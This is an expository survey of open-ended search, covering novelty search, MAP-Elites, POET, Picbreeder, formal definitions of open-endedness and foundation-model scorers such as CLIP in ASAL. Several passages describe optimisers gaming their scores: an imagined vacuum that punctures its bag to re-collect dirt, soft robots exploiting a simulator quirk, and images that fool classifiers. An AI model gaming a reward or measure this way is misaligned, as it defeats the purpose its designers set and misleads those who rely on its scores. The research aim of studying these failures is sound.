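# Foundation models as judges of novelty and interestingness in open-ended search, and the unexpected behaviour such search produces

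## Search without a fixed goal, and what pretrained models add to it

Open-ended search is a family of computer methods that keep producing new artefacts and saving the worthwhile ones, with no single final target. The artefacts can be pictures, simulated creatures, obstacle courses or computer programs. The methods come mostly from evolutionary computation, which breeds solutions by copying, mutating and selecting them, and from artificial life, which studies lifelike behaviour in simulations. Both fields are modelled on biological evolution, which produced wings and brains without either being a goal and is still producing new forms.

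Since about 2023, researchers have used foundation models for part of the search, particularly to judge which artefacts are worth saving. Foundation models are large neural networks pretrained on broad data, such as the language models behind chatbots. Researchers turned to them because of a weakness in ordinary search.

### Deception

Most search methods follow an objective. A programmer writes a function that scores each candidate (the score is called fitness in evolutionary computation), and the computer makes small changes to the better candidates and keeps whatever scores higher. This works when small improvements lead all the way to the goal. Often they lead to a local optimum, a candidate that scores higher than all similar ones but is still far from what the programmer wanted.

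A problem is deceptive when its objective steers the search into such dead ends. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, illustrate this with a Chinese finger trap, where pulling achieves nothing and one must push the fingers further in to get them out. A search that scored each move by how far out the fingers had come would discard the push inward. That push is a stepping stone, a move that doesn't solve the problem but leads to a solution.

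Their main test is a simulated robot in a maze. A small neural network steers the robot using six distance sensors and a crude compass that points to the exit, and evolution alters the network's wiring and weights. The objective-driven version scores each network by how close its robot finishes to the exit. In the hard maze, dead ends lead toward the exit, so the robot must first move away from the exit to reach it.

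Novelty search leaves the exit out of the score. It describes a robot's behaviour by the spot where the robot stopped, and it rewards spots far from earlier ones. The novelty ρ of a candidate x is the average distance to its k nearest neighbours:

ρ(x) = (1/k) × [dist(x, μ₁) + dist(x, μ₂) + … + dist(x, μₖ)]

Here μ₁ to μₖ are the k most similar behaviours in the current population and in an archive of past discoveries. A candidate whose novelty exceeds a threshold enters the archive permanently, so a robot that reaches a corner others have already reached gets a low novelty score. The program checks whether a robot has reached the exit only to determine when to stop the search.

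On the hard maze, novelty search found a working controller in 39 of 40 runs. Search by distance to the exit succeeded in three (a later passage of the paper gives four), no better than choosing parents at random, which succeeded in four. On an easier maze, novelty search and distance-based search both succeeded in every run, but novelty search took about 18,000 trials on average and distance-based search about 56,000.

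Deception is easy to find in mazes, since the designer can put the walls wherever they mislead most, but it also occurs in other tasks. In a second experiment, Lehman and Stanley evolved two-legged walkers, and those selected for novelty walked significantly further than those selected for distance. *Overcoming Deception in Evolution of Cognitive Behaviors* describes tasks in which an agent had to communicate, remember or learn. Evolution toward the objective often settled on simple behaviour that did none of these, while novelty search often evolved the required ability.

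### The archive loop

Novelty search is one version of a loop that most open-ended search shares:

1. Pick a parent from the archive, the stored collection of past artefacts.
2. Vary it, by changing a few numbers, rewriting some code or mixing it with another artefact.
3. Score the result. The scorer may be a formula, a simulator's measurement, a person or a model.
4. Keep the new artefact or drop it, and begin again.

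The program measures novelty against the archive. The archive can also supply starting points, so the search can return to something it found thousands of steps earlier. In novelty search proper, most parents come from the current population, but later methods choose parents directly from the archive. The rule in step 4 is important because keeping only the highest scorer would turn the loop into search by objective.

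One popular rule is to keep the best artefact of every kind. Methods that follow it are called quality diversity methods, and *Discovering the Elite Hypervolume by Leveraging Interspecies Correlation* (Vassiliades and Mouret, 2018) describes them as searching for the highest performer in each behavioural niche. The standard example is MAP-Elites, which *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (Mouret and Clune, 2015) describes in detail. The user chooses a measure of performance, say a robot's speed, and a few features of interest, say its height and weight. The program divides the space of features into a grid, generates a batch of random designs, and files each one in the cell for its height and weight. It then repeatedly picks a random occupied cell, makes an altered copy of the design there, measures the copy, and puts it in the matching cell if that cell is empty or its current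 occupant, called its elite, is slower.

A tall, heavy robot therefore never has to outrun a short, light one. Mouret and Clune tried this on simulated soft robots made of small cubes of muscle, soft tissue and stiff "bone". The two features were the share of bone and the share of filled cubes. A single run produced fast bipeds that look something like rabbits. At higher shares of bone, it also produced slow bipeds that look like turtles under a massive shell and that a search for speed alone would have discarded.

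The evidence is mixed on whether the variety also helps to find the single best design. MAP-Elites beat ordinary evolution at this on a pattern-recognition task for small neural networks. On the soft robots it showed no significant advantage in top speed, and the authors called all their data preliminary. Perhaps more tellingly, when they traced the ancestry of four elites from the pattern-recognition task, they found that the lines of descent had passed through distant regions of the grid. MAP-Elites takes a lot of computation because, as Vassiliades and Mouret note, it needs a great many evaluations.

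MAP-Elites varies the solutions to a fixed problem. *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2019) varies both the problems and the solutions. POET keeps a list of pairs, each with an obstacle course and a neural network that controls a two-legged walker on it. It trains each walker on its own course and periodically tests the walkers on one another's courses, replacing a course's current walker if another does better. It also periodically mutates existing courses to make new ones. To exclude courses that are too hard or too easy, POET adds a new course only if the walker that comes with it scores between 50 and 300, on a scale where 230 counts as solving the course. Courses unlike the existing ones have priority.

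One episode from these runs shows how swapping walkers between courses can help. On a flat course, a walker had learnt to shuffle along in a crouch, which was enough there. At iteration 400, the search made a mutated copy of the course with small stumps. A copy of the walker kept stumbling over them until, several hundred iterations later, it had learnt to stand up and jump. At iteration 1,175, this upright walker moved back to the flat course and replaced the crouching one. Given 3,000 iterations, the upright gait reached a score of 349, while the original walker, without the transfer, never stood up and reached 309.

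Wang and colleagues also trained fresh walkers directly on five of the hard courses that POET had solved. The best score on any of them was below 40. These walkers learnt to move forward and then freeze at the first serious obstacle, because falling carried a 100-point penalty and standing still carried none. A step-by-step curriculum leading to the same courses worked for the milder ones and failed on the rest. When the researchers switched off the transfers, POET itself solved none of the courses in its hardest class. The comparison favours POET somewhat, since it used only courses that POET had already generated and solved, and the researchers acknowledge that fair statistics are difficult for a method with no target set in advance. POET is also limited to courses made of gaps, stumps, steps and rough ground, each set by a few numbers, so it cannot produce a new kind of obstacle such as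 a river.

### Picbreeder

The most influential demonstration of stepping stones relied on human choices. On Picbreeder, a website opened in August 2007, visitors breed pictures (Secretan, Beato and colleagues, 2011). A visitor selects the appealing images from a set, receives a new set of their mutated offspring, and repeats this until an image seems worth publishing. Any other visitor can then branch from the published image and breed it in a different direction. The site as a whole had no goal, though individual users might have had their own. Each image comes from a small network that takes a pixel's position and returns its brightness, and these networks start simple and gain parts as they breed.

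Three years after Picbreeder opened, it held more than 7,500 published images, 88.1% of them branched from another image. Branching let users continue from earlier work, so an image could keep evolving after one person tired. An average session lasted about 20 generations, while the average image had about 151 generations behind it, built up over nearly ten earlier sessions. Secretan and colleagues also found that most of the top-rated images did not come from top-rated parents, which is a reason to keep unpopular images.

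Woolley and Stanley (2011), in *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, then tested whether an algorithm could evolve these pictures when given them as targets. They took six images from Picbreeder and ran the site's evolutionary algorithm on the same kind of network, but used a formula to select images by their resemblance to the target. They did 20 runs of up to 30,000 generations for each target, with a population ten times the size of Picbreeder's.

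| Target image | Generations on Picbreeder | Runs that reached it (of 20) | Average generations in those runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 1 | 14 | 3,774 |
| Crescent | 12 | 11 | 3,500 |
| Eye | 12 | 1 | 4,840 |
| Warp | 5 | 0 | – |
| Butterfly | 90 | 0 | – |
| Skull | 74 | 0 | – |

The Skull's ancestors on the site looked like a crescent, a doughnut and a dish. Users picked them because they liked them, but a formula that rewarded resemblance to a skull would not have selected them. Even the networks that successfully reproduced the Crescent were more complex than the original, with about 20 functions on average instead of seven.

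A pixel-based comparison is arguably a crude objective, but Woolley and Stanley reply that a better one would do worse, because it would score the doughnut even lower for not looking like a skull. That seems right for these images, though it does not show that every objective fails this way. A stronger objection is that requiring the automated runs to reproduce the Skull holds them to a standard Picbreeder never met. Its users found the Skull once, without being asked to, and nothing suggests they could find it again from scratch. Woolley and Stanley largely accept this and answer that the main result is the steady supply of interesting pictures, whatever they show. A narrower conclusion holds despite both objections. Resemblance to the goal can be a poor guide to which ancestors to keep, and a person's sense that something is interesting in its own right can be a better one.

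### New yet trivial

That lesson is hard to apply to automated search, because in Picbreeder a crowd of users did the scoring. Stanley reports in his slides, *The Picbreeder Experiment*, that more than 1,000 users had published almost 10,000 images after seven years, or about four a day. A single run of novelty search on the hard maze took about 35,000 evaluations on average. People cannot evaluate that many candidates quickly enough, so for a long time the scorer had to be a formula.

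Novelty is the obvious formula, but *Abandoning Objectives* had already shown its weakness. When Lehman and Stanley removed two outer walls from the hard maze, robots could endlessly find new places to stop in the empty space outside without learning anything about mazes. Novelty search had almost never failed with the walls in place, but now it solved the maze in only 5 of 100 runs. Search by distance to the goal solved it in two, so returning to the objective did not fix the problem. The walls had helped the scorer by ruling out most behaviours that were new but not useful.

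Most spaces worth searching have no such walls. The number of possible images, programs or simulations that differ from all earlier ones is practically unlimited, and nearly all of them are dull. Success then depends on how the program measures difference. In the walled maze, novelty search succeeded in only 11 of 40 runs when Lehman and Stanley described a robot's behaviour by its distance from the exit alone, which made robots in quite different places look alike.

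Researchers have tried to write a formula for interestingness, using measures of complexity, surprise and lifelikeness. Kumar, Lu and colleagues (2024) review several of these measures in *Automating the Search for Artificial Life with Foundation Models* and conclude that they almost always miss part of the human notion they are meant to capture.

Search makes such gaps worse. A formula may track interest well enough across ordinary examples, but an optimiser pushes towards the formula's extreme values, where it no longer tracks interest. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020), in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, imagine a robot vacuum cleaner, rewarded for the dirt it collects, that punctures its own bag and collects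 the same dirt for ever. Scoring well on a measure while failing its purpose is usually called reward hacking or, more broadly, objective hacking.

The vacuum cleaner example is invented, but real cases are common enough that *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects anecdotes from researchers in evolutionary computation and artificial life. Mouret and Clune found another case in their map of soft robot designs, which contained an odd island of fast robots. These were all upright sheets one cube thick, and they owed their speed to some quirk of the simulator.

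Ecoffet and colleagues give a reason to expect more trouble of this kind in open-ended search than elsewhere. In ordinary optimisation, the designer usually translates what they want directly into a score. In open-ended search, the score is often a guess about which pressures will eventually produce something the designer would want, so it can differ more from what the designer intended.

### Where a foundation model fits in

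In *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024) formally define open-endedness in terms of what an observer can learn. They see the field's main difficulty as getting a search to regularly produce artefacts that are both novel and interesting to humans. They think foundation models can help because they have trained on vast amounts of human data, and people tend to write about, photograph and share what they find interesting, so the models should have picked up some of that taste. Experiments can test this hypothesis.

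A program can use the supposed taste in two ways. One is through embeddings, the lists of numbers by which a model represents images or texts, arranged so that similar items lie close together. CLIP, a model trained on images and their accompanying text from the internet, embeds both in the same space, so a picture of a caterpillar lands near the word "caterpillar". Distance between embeddings can replace distance between pixels or stopping points in the novelty formula, and two patterns of static that differ in every pixel may then count as nearly the same. Kumar and colleagues used CLIP this way to search through artificial-life simulations. Some years earlier, researchers had used image classifiers as scorers.

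The other way is to ask a language model whether a new artefact is interesting. The program gives the model a description of the artefact, often along with descriptions of earlier ones, and uses the answer to decide whether to keep it. A foundation model that stands in for a person's judgement like this is called a model of interestingness. Unlike an embedding distance, it can take instructions about what to count as interesting and give reasons for its verdict, though those reasons may not be what produced the verdict.

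A foundation model can play three roles in the search loop. It can propose variations, in step 2. Random mutations mostly break a computer program, whereas a language model can rewrite the program in ways that still run and that a programmer might have tried. The model can also set tasks. POET did this by slightly changing the numbers that defined its obstacle courses, but a language model can describe tasks in words, which gives it far more to choose from than gaps and stumps. Finally, the model can score the results, in step 3. One system may use a model for all three roles, and descriptions of such systems do not always distinguish them, which makes it hard to tell which role produced a given result.

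A model that proposes poor variations wastes computation, but a sound scorer will discard them. A model that sets poor tasks wastes training, but a check like POET's "neither too hard nor too easy" prevents some of the damage. No similar check corrects a poor scorer. It fills the archive with the wrong artefacts, later ones descend from those, and any stepping stone it discards is lost unless the search finds it again. Scoring is therefore the main subject here, and proposals and tasks are discussed where they affect it. Goodhart's law also applies to learned measures, so a search that can exploit a formula can, in principle, exploit a model's judgements.

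## What open-endedness means and whether it can be measured

If an open-ended search is one that keeps producing new and worthwhile artefacts, its definition must also specify to whom they must be new and by what standard they are worthwhile. Hughes and colleagues address both by adding an observer who sees the artefacts one at a time and tries to predict later ones.

### Novel and learnable

Number the artefacts 1, 2, 3 and so on. After seeing the first t of them, the observer has a statistical model of the system, which could be a trained neural network or just a person's expectations, and uses it to predict a later artefact, number T. The loss ℓ(t, T) is the size of the error in that prediction. E[ℓ(t, T)] is its expected value, the average one would get over many identical copies of the system. The system is open-ended for this observer if it meets two conditions:

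Novelty: for every t and every T > t, there is a T′ > T such that E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)]

Learnability: for every T and all t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)]

Novelty requires that, with the observer's knowledge fixed at time t, every future artefact is eventually followed by one (number T′) that is harder to predict. Learnability requires that a longer history, t′, always gives a better prediction than a shorter one, t.

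An expected loss of T − t would satisfy both conditions, since it is larger for later artefacts and shrinks as the observer sees more of them. So would 1 − ½^(T − t), which never exceeds 1 and whose increases halve at each step. The definition therefore sets no minimum on how much more surprising later artefacts must be, and a system can qualify even when its surprises have practically stopped growing. Learnability is very demanding, because a single artefact that misleads the observer violates it. Hughes and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest a looser version in which a longer history is merely unlikely to make predictions worse.

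Interestingness enters the definition through the loss, not as a separate term in either formula. The loss counts only errors about features the observer cares to learn. Hughes and colleagues give the example of a research student following another laboratory's papers. The student attends to the method and ignores the font, so a surprising font adds nothing to the loss. The observer must choose the loss before knowing anything about the system. Otherwise, the student could leave the papers unread, invent a private line of research and use it to declare the laboratory open-ended. This definition is precise, but the old difficulty remains in the choice of ℓ, because someone still has to find a loss that tracks what people care about.

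### Hard cases

A screen of random static scores high on a simple novelty measure because no two frames match. Agents rewarded for failing to predict what they see can get stuck in front of such noise. An observer of the static first learns how often each shade appears, but from any given history, all future frames are on average equally hard to predict, so the static fails this definition's novelty requirement. If someone keeps switching the screen to arbitrary new channels, each switch may bring novelty, but the screen fails the learnability requirement because earlier channels don't help the observer predict the next one.

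A system that loops also fails the novelty requirement. If it cycles through the same hundred artefacts, one of them is the hardest to predict given what the observer knows, and no later artefact is harder to predict. Hughes and colleagues mention a less obvious loop, in which an agent never stops learning but only cycles among a handful of strategies.

Whether a sequence seems open-ended can depend on the observer's memory. A person reading harder and harder Wikipedia articles, ordered so that each prepares them for the next, would find the sequence open-ended until they began to forget. If they no longer remember what a derivative is, they will find the article on the chain rule harder, so having read more no longer helps, even though the articles haven't changed.

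In other cases, whether a system is open-ended depends entirely on the observer, and observers can disagree about the same sequence of designs without any of them being mistaken. Suppose a system designs aircraft. A mouse may find every design unexpected but learns nothing about flight from them. A student of aerospace engineering finds the designs surprising and instructive, so for the student the system is open-ended. An alien with vast knowledge of aircraft understands all the designs and finds none of them new.

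Hughes and colleagues accept that a system can also lose its open-endedness over time by becoming too inventive for its observer. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learnt Go by playing against itself, produced a series of ever stronger players. At some point an average human would have found the play too strange to learn from, and the series would have stopped being open-ended for that person. An expert could have followed it for longer. An oracle who already knew perfect play would never have seen anything new in it. Hughes and colleagues also treat this loss of open-endedness as a safety problem, since people who can't follow the artefacts can't guide the search.

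A system can meet the definition for a suitable observer without exploring its whole domain. For example, later work found strategies that self-play had not discovered, which beat reimplementations of AlphaZero and were simple enough for amateurs to learn.

### Measures from artificial life

Researchers in artificial life had been trying to recognise open-ended evolution for decades before this, mostly without an outside observer. Two of their standard systems are Tierra, which the biologist Thomas Ray built around 1990, and Avida, which followed it. In Tierra, short programs copy themselves in a shared memory and compete for space and processor time. Ray supplied the first self-copying program but nothing to score its descendants. Parasites soon evolved that reproduced by running their neighbours' copying code. Avida gives each program its own memory and lets the experimenter reward useful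 calculations.

Evolutionary activity statistics were an early attempt to measure how inventive such systems are. Mark Bedau, Norman Packard and their co-workers gave each component of a system, such as a gene, a counter that goes up for as long as the component survives. Since some components survive by luck, they paired each run with a "shadow" run without selection and looked for activity above the shadow run's level. In 1997 they compared two artificial systems with the fossil record and found that cumulative activity rose over time only in the fossil record.

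A later set of measures called MODES discards any organism whose descendants die out within a chosen number of generations, then tracks change, novelty, diversity and complexity among the rest. These measures do not transfer well to other systems, and *Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks* (2025) notes that some of the metrics make sense only in Avida.

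For systems that generate tasks, the best-known measure is ANNECS, the accumulated number of novel environments created and solved. It comes from Enhanced POET, the 2020 successor to POET, which generates obstacle courses and trains simulated walkers on them. A course counts if it was neither too easy nor too hard for the walkers trained up to then and a walker later solved it. The count kept rising in Enhanced POET after it had flattened in the original, whose courses could vary in only a few ways. ANNECS is useful for comparing two such closely related systems, but it can't fall, and it treats every course that passes the test as equally novel, so a long series of minor variations could also keep it rising.

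All of these measures use something the program can record, such as survival or a solved course, as a proxy for an observer's interest. Channon, Bedau and colleagues (2024) report in *Editorial Introduction to the 2024 Special Issue on Open-Ended Evolution* that researchers broadly agree on the hallmarks of open-endedness, chiefly an ongoing supply of new adaptations and ongoing growth in complexity. The field has few agreed examples of systems that show them. In a 2019 paper, which Taylor discusses in *The Importance of Open-Endedness (for the Sake of Open-Endedness)*, Arend Hintze presented a simple evolving program that he said met every proposed requirement. If he is right, either open-endedness is much easier to achieve than people thought, or the requirements don't capture what people cared about. Hintze concluded that the field should first define complexity and diversity properly.

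### Counting useful information

Zhu and Van Roy (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning*, object that defining open-endedness by novelty and learnability leaves out improvement. An agent could keep producing new strategies, each helping an observer predict the next, without getting better at anything. They instead measure how much an agent must know to perform as well as it does.

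They work with bandits, the simplest kind of learning problem, named after slot machines. At each step the agent picks an action and receives a noisy reward. How good each action is depends on an unknown quantity θ. The bit-equivalent of a reward level ρ is the least information about θ that an agent needs in order to choose actions worth ρ on average:

B(ρ) = the smallest I(θ; A) over all ways of choosing an action A with expected reward of at least ρ

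I(θ; A) is the mutual information between θ and the action, which measures how much knowing one reveals about the other. Zhu and Van Roy call an environment open-ended if some agent can earn rewards whose bit-equivalent, averaged over the run so far, grows at least in proportion to the run's length.

That excludes the familiar cases. With eight slot machines, for example, an agent needs at most three bits of information to play perfectly, because three bits are enough to identify the best machine. The agent could acquire far more information by measuring each machine's payout to a million decimal places, but the extra digits would not improve its choice.

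An infinite row of machines also fails, even when rewards have no ceiling. Suppose the machines' average payouts are independent draws from a bell curve, so that a better machine always exists. After T steps the agent has tried at most T machines, and naming one of them takes at most log T units of information. This bound grows ever more slowly. Nothing learnt about one machine helps with another, so further searching yields only a slightly better machine from a slightly larger sample.

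Their example of an environment that passes is the "insatiable linear bandit". It works like an endless row of switches, each with a hidden value drawn from a bell curve with mean −1 and standard deviation 1, so only about one in six is worth turning on. The agent chooses any finite set of switches and receives the sum of their values, plus noise. It can keep every good switch it identifies turned on, so each discovery adds to the last. Rewards don't have to be unbounded, since a variant that gives only 0 or 1, with the sum determining the odds, is still open-ended.

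Standard learning methods also fail in this environment. An agent using Thompson sampling draws a random guess about everything unknown, consistent with the evidence so far, and acts as if the guess were true. With infinitely many untested switches, infinitely many look good in any such guess, and the agent tries to turn them all on. Restricting the agent to the first M switches avoids this but limits its useful knowledge to M bits. Letting the agent consider more switches as it learns does work, but the designer has to supply the schedule.

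Zhu and Van Roy can prove all of this because their setting is so simple. Their definition does not yet cover environments that change or have states, so it excludes nearly every system people call open-ended. It also depends on a reward, which Picbreeder did not have. The bit-equivalent therefore could not describe what Picbreeder's users were doing, but Hughes and colleagues' definition could.

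### The objection that no measure can work

Susan Stepney and Simon Hickinbotham think attempts to quantify open-endedness are misguided, because any measure depends on a model of how the system behaves. An open-ended system will eventually do something outside that model, and the measure will not capture what matters most.

Banzhaf, Baumgaertner and colleagues (2016) distinguish three kinds of novelty in *Defining and simulating open-ended novelty*, which Stepney (2025) restates with slightly different names in *Towards origins of virtual artificial life*. Variation is a new instance of a kind the model already contains, such as a taller stump on one of POET's courses. Innovation changes the model by adding a new kind of thing, such as a river. Transformation requires a new concept even to describe it, as would happen if the walkers began building courses for one another. Only a system that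 continually produces innovations and transformations is open-ended in this sense. Stepney concludes that many simulations with fixed code can't be open-ended, however long they run, because the code determines in advance what is possible. By that standard, POET produces only variation, yet Hughes and colleagues use it as one of their main examples of an open-ended system.

Hughes and colleagues reply that open-endedness becomes measurable once the experimenter chooses a fixed observer. If the observer is a person, the experimenter can test how well people predict the system. A language model or a learning algorithm could also be the observer, and Kumar and colleagues' open-endedness score for simulations relies on a pretrained model in a similar way. Hughes and colleagues add that reasonable observers might eventually agree about which systems are open-ended. This would happen if all their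 predictions approached those of Solomonoff induction, an idealised method that weighs all computable explanations of the data.

The reply is partly right, because an observer who keeps learning revises their model as the system changes, so the measure isn't tied to their initial model. But the loss is fixed from the start, so an observer whose loss covers only the shape of the ground would record nothing unusual if POET's walkers began to signal to one another. Agreement among ideal observers is also little help in measuring a real system, because no computer can carry out Solomonoff induction exactly.

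In practice the two sides are closer than this suggests. Stepney and Hickinbotham did take measurements in eight long runs of Stringmol, a system in which strings of code copy one another and parasitic strings exploit the copiers. They began with general measures of evolutionary activity, saw how the strings were fighting off parasites, and then built measures for those defences. Their work counts against relying on one measure chosen beforehand, but it is compatible with using an observer who can change what they look for.

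### What a finite run can show

The formal definition of open-endedness covers infinite time, but every experiment is finite, so no experiment can prove that a system meets the learnability condition. One clear case in which a longer history made predictions worse on average would refute it. A finite experiment can neither prove nor refute novelty, because surprises may stop after the experiment ends, and something harder to predict may follow a plateau.

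Hughes and colleagues therefore also define finite open-endedness, up to a time horizon τ. Their example is AdA, a DeepMind agent trained on a space of 25 billion possible tasks in a simulated three-dimensional world. Its novelty began to level off after about a month of training, so they call it open-ended with a horizon of about one month. The idea is sensible, but no finite run can satisfy the novelty condition exactly, because the last artefact before the horizon has no successor within it. The condition must instead require a trend and specify how steep and how steady that trend must be.

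A definition of open-endedness that required endless novelty would exclude every deterministic simulation that runs without outside input in a fixed amount of memory. Such a program has finitely many states, so it must eventually return to an earlier one, and from then on it repeats for ever. But even a strip of 100 on-off cells has about 10³⁰ states, and at a billion steps a second it could run for about 40 trillion years before repeating.

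Adams, Zenil and colleagues (2017), in *Formal Definitions of Unbounded Evolution and Innovation Reveal Universal Mechanisms*, turn this limit into a test. They count a system's evolution as unbounded if it goes longer without repeating than an isolated system of its size could be expected to. This can happen when outside influences keep changing the system's rules. One can test very small systems by running them. Life on Earth is finite too, and *Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution* calls it "effectively open-ended" on geological timescales because it shows no clear sign of running out of new forms.

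That also seems the right sort of claim to make about artificial systems, with the timescale stated. A finite run can show that one system kept going longer than another on the same budget, and it can help identify what stopped a system. Enlarging AdA's network let it handle a wider range of worlds, and so did giving it more tasks, which suggests that network size and the number of tasks had both limited its progress. A plateau that keeps receding as resources grow is better evidence of open-endedness than a single long run that ends before the curve flattens.

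### Whether superhuman AI must be open-ended

Hughes and colleagues use their definition to argue that open-endedness is essential for artificial superhuman intelligence. They take "superhuman" to mean able to do a wide range of tasks at a level no human can match. They argue that such a system would have to discover solutions that people have not found, and so would have to produce novelty.

This implies some novelty, but not endless novelty. An AI with a huge, fixed repertoire of superhuman skills would fit the description, yet it would eventually stop surprising observers who studied it. Hughes and colleagues describe a comparable case, in which an algorithm built to create an AI that passes the Turing test has no need to produce anything new once it succeeds. One could reply that a superhuman intelligence must by definition be able to keep making discoveries. That would make the step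 valid, but only by assuming most of what the argument was meant to establish.

The argument also requires the discoveries to be learnable for people. Hughes and colleagues appeal to usefulness and safety, since humans can't direct or benefit from what they can't understand. This is a good reason to want a learnable superhuman AI, but it doesn't show that every superhuman AI would be learnable. An AI whose work no human could understand would still be superhuman. The conclusion is better supported as a claim about the kind of superhuman AI that would be worth building.

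Hughes and colleagues then claim that foundation models are not open-ended. A model trained on a fixed collection of data resembles the screen of static, only much richer. An observer who had learnt the distribution of its training data would have nothing more to learn from its output. They grant that such a model may still look open-ended to people, because no human has learnt the distribution of the internet. They also grant that the comparison no longer holds if the model is retrained on new data or given new material in its context. Those exceptions matter more now than they did in 2024, because developers also train models by reinforcement learning and run them as agents that act on the results of their own experiments.

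Hughes and colleagues don't rule out that a large enough dataset could teach a model to be open-ended, but they think this route is inefficient and expect faster progress from a system that gathers its own evidence, as scientists do. Discovery involves trying something, seeing what happens and adjusting, and people seldom write down the whole process. Their forecast is about efficiency, and the formal definition doesn't particularly support it. The spread of training by trial and error fits the forecast, although much of that training aims at fixed goals and isn't otherwise open-ended.

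Finally, they propose combining foundation models, which supply breadth and a sense of what people find relevant, with the algorithms of open-ended search. Open-endedness alone doesn't provide breadth. AlphaGo, for example, is open-ended by their definition but can only play Go. Momennejad and Raileanu (2026), in *A Compositional Framework for Open-ended Intelligence*, doubt that accumulating stepping stones leads to general ability. An agent with a library of skills can reuse one in a similar situation, but it may not be able to take the skill apart and use the pieces in a different kind of world. They instead define open-endedness by what a system can build from a small set of basic operations, such as comparing or retrieving, and rules for combining them. On their account, a discovery is interesting if it expands what the system can build. Interest then depends on the system and requires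 no observer, but an unlimited set of combinations can still be mostly dull.

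## Novelty measured in a pretrained model's representation

A novelty search that compares pictures pixel by pixel has as much trouble with movement as with static. When a shape drifts from one corner to another, its pixels no longer match, even though the shape is the same. Distances in a pretrained network's representation should be less sensitive to such changes.

### Innovation Engines

Anh Nguyen, Jason Yosinski and Jeff Clune proposed the Innovation Engine in 2015 to automate what Picbreeder's users had done by hand. *Creative Generation of 3D Objects with Deep Learning and Innovation Engines*, by Lehman, Risi and Clune, describes it as a combination of MAP-Elites and an image classifier that had learnt from more than a million photographs to sort pictures into 1,000 categories, such as starfish and baseballs. For any picture, the classifier returns a confidence for every category.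 Each category was a cell in the MAP-Elites grid. The engine repeatedly copied a picture from a random cell, mutated the copy, and put it in any cell where the classifier gave it a higher confidence than the current occupant. The pictures came from the same kind of network as Picbreeder's.

A picture bred for one category could therefore become the ancestor of the best picture in another. The University of Oslo's *ICCC'24 update* reports that in the original image experiments, 17.9% of the pictures that became the new best in their category had a parent from a different category. For a later engine that worked with sounds, the figure was 63.2%.

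A competitive university art show accepted some of the pictures and gave them an award. But the engine's measure of interestingness never changed, as Lehman and colleagues point out. A striking picture of something outside the 1,000 categories would get a low confidence in all of them, so the engine would discard it.

### Images that fool classifiers

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) also showed, in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, that this kind of scorer can fail badly. They ran MAP-Elites with a classifier's confidence as the score, hoping to produce recognisable images. Most of the images were unrecognisable, but the classifier still labelled them confidently. After 5,000 generations, its median confidence across the 1,000 categories was 88%, about the same as for real photographs.

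The images had some features of the categories they were assigned to. The "starfish" had the orange of a starfish and the blue of water, and the "baseball" had red stitching on a white background. Nguyen and colleagues think this happens because a classifier learns only what separates one category from the others. Red stitching is enough to rule out the other 999 categories, so a picture can score highly without looking like a whole baseball. Many of the images also repeated one feature. The extra copies often raised the classifier's confidence slightly, since it fell when the researchers erased some of them.

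How often a search finds such images depends on how it makes them. When evolution set every pixel separately, the classifier's median confidence after 20,000 generations was only 22%. The search still found images for 45 categories that scored at least 99%, and many of these resembled static. The Picbreeder-style networks fooled the classifier far more often, because drawing regular patterns helped the search find the features that raised the classifier's confidence.

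Nguyen and colleagues tried two remedies. One was to average the confidences of three classifiers with different architectures, but after 4,000 generations evolution had still produced fooling images that scored at least 90% in 231 categories. The other was to add a category for fooling images and retrain the classifier, which cut the median confidence that evolution could reach from 88% to 12%. But the retrained classifier also put 45 of 70 recognisable images from Picbreeder in the new category, because it had learnt to detect the kind of network that drew the images. As a scorer for open-ended search, it would have rejected many pictures that people had liked enough to publish.

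The art-show pictures and the fooling images came from the same kind of run, so the impression a run gives depends a good deal on which images one looks at. Lehman and colleagues tested more directly how the network's confidence relates to human judgement in 2016, when they extended the Innovation Engine to three-dimensional objects. They rendered each object from six angles and multiplied the six confidences. In each question, 23 people then ranked three images by their resemblance to a named category. One image had earned a high confidence for that category, one had earned about 0.2, and one showed an object evolved for a different category. People mostly ranked them in that order, and as a group they did not prefer the object from the wrong category on any question.

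This is some evidence that confidence tracks resemblance, but the test was easy because the participants knew the category in advance. Even with the fooling images, people could often see the reason for a label once they were told what it was. In the 3D experiments, allowing the background colour to evolve along with the object significantly raised the classifier's confidence. A classifier may be more confident that an object is a fish when the background is blue, so the search could raise the score without improving the object.

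Lehman and colleagues suggest running novelty search on the classifier's internal features and ignoring its labels. With no list of categories to fill, the search would look for objects that the network represents differently from earlier ones.

### ASAL: simulations scored by CLIP

ASAL (Automated Search for Artificial Life) applies much the same idea to simulations, but replaces the classifier with CLIP, which was trained far more broadly. Kumar and colleagues developed it because the behaviour of an artificial-life simulation is hard to predict from its rules, so researchers had mostly found interesting simulations by intuition and trial and error.

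The researcher first chooses a substrate, the family of simulations to search. The list of numbers θ picks out one simulation from this family. It can determine how the simulation starts, how each state leads to the next and how the program draws the state as a picture. Kumar and colleagues used five substrates:

| Substrate | What it simulates | What the search varies | Searches run |
|---|---|---|---|
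| Life-like cellular automata | A grid of on-off cells | 18 yes-or-no settings | Novelty over time |
| Lenia | A version of such a grid with continuous space, time and cell values | 45 numbers for the rules, 3,072 for the starting pattern | Prompt, diversity |
| Boids | 128 bird-like objects, each steering by its 16 neighbours | The weights of the steering network they share | Prompt, diversity |
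| Particle Life | Particles of six types that attract or repel one another | The strengths and distances of these forces | Prompt, diversity |
| Neural cellular automata | A grid with a neural network as its update rule | The network's weights | Sequence of prompts |

To score a simulation with parameters θ, ASAL runs it for T steps, draws the result and passes the picture to CLIP, which produces an embedding z(θ, T). The similarity s(a, b) of two embeddings is 1 when they are identical and lower the more they differ. ASAL has three scores, one for each kind of search.

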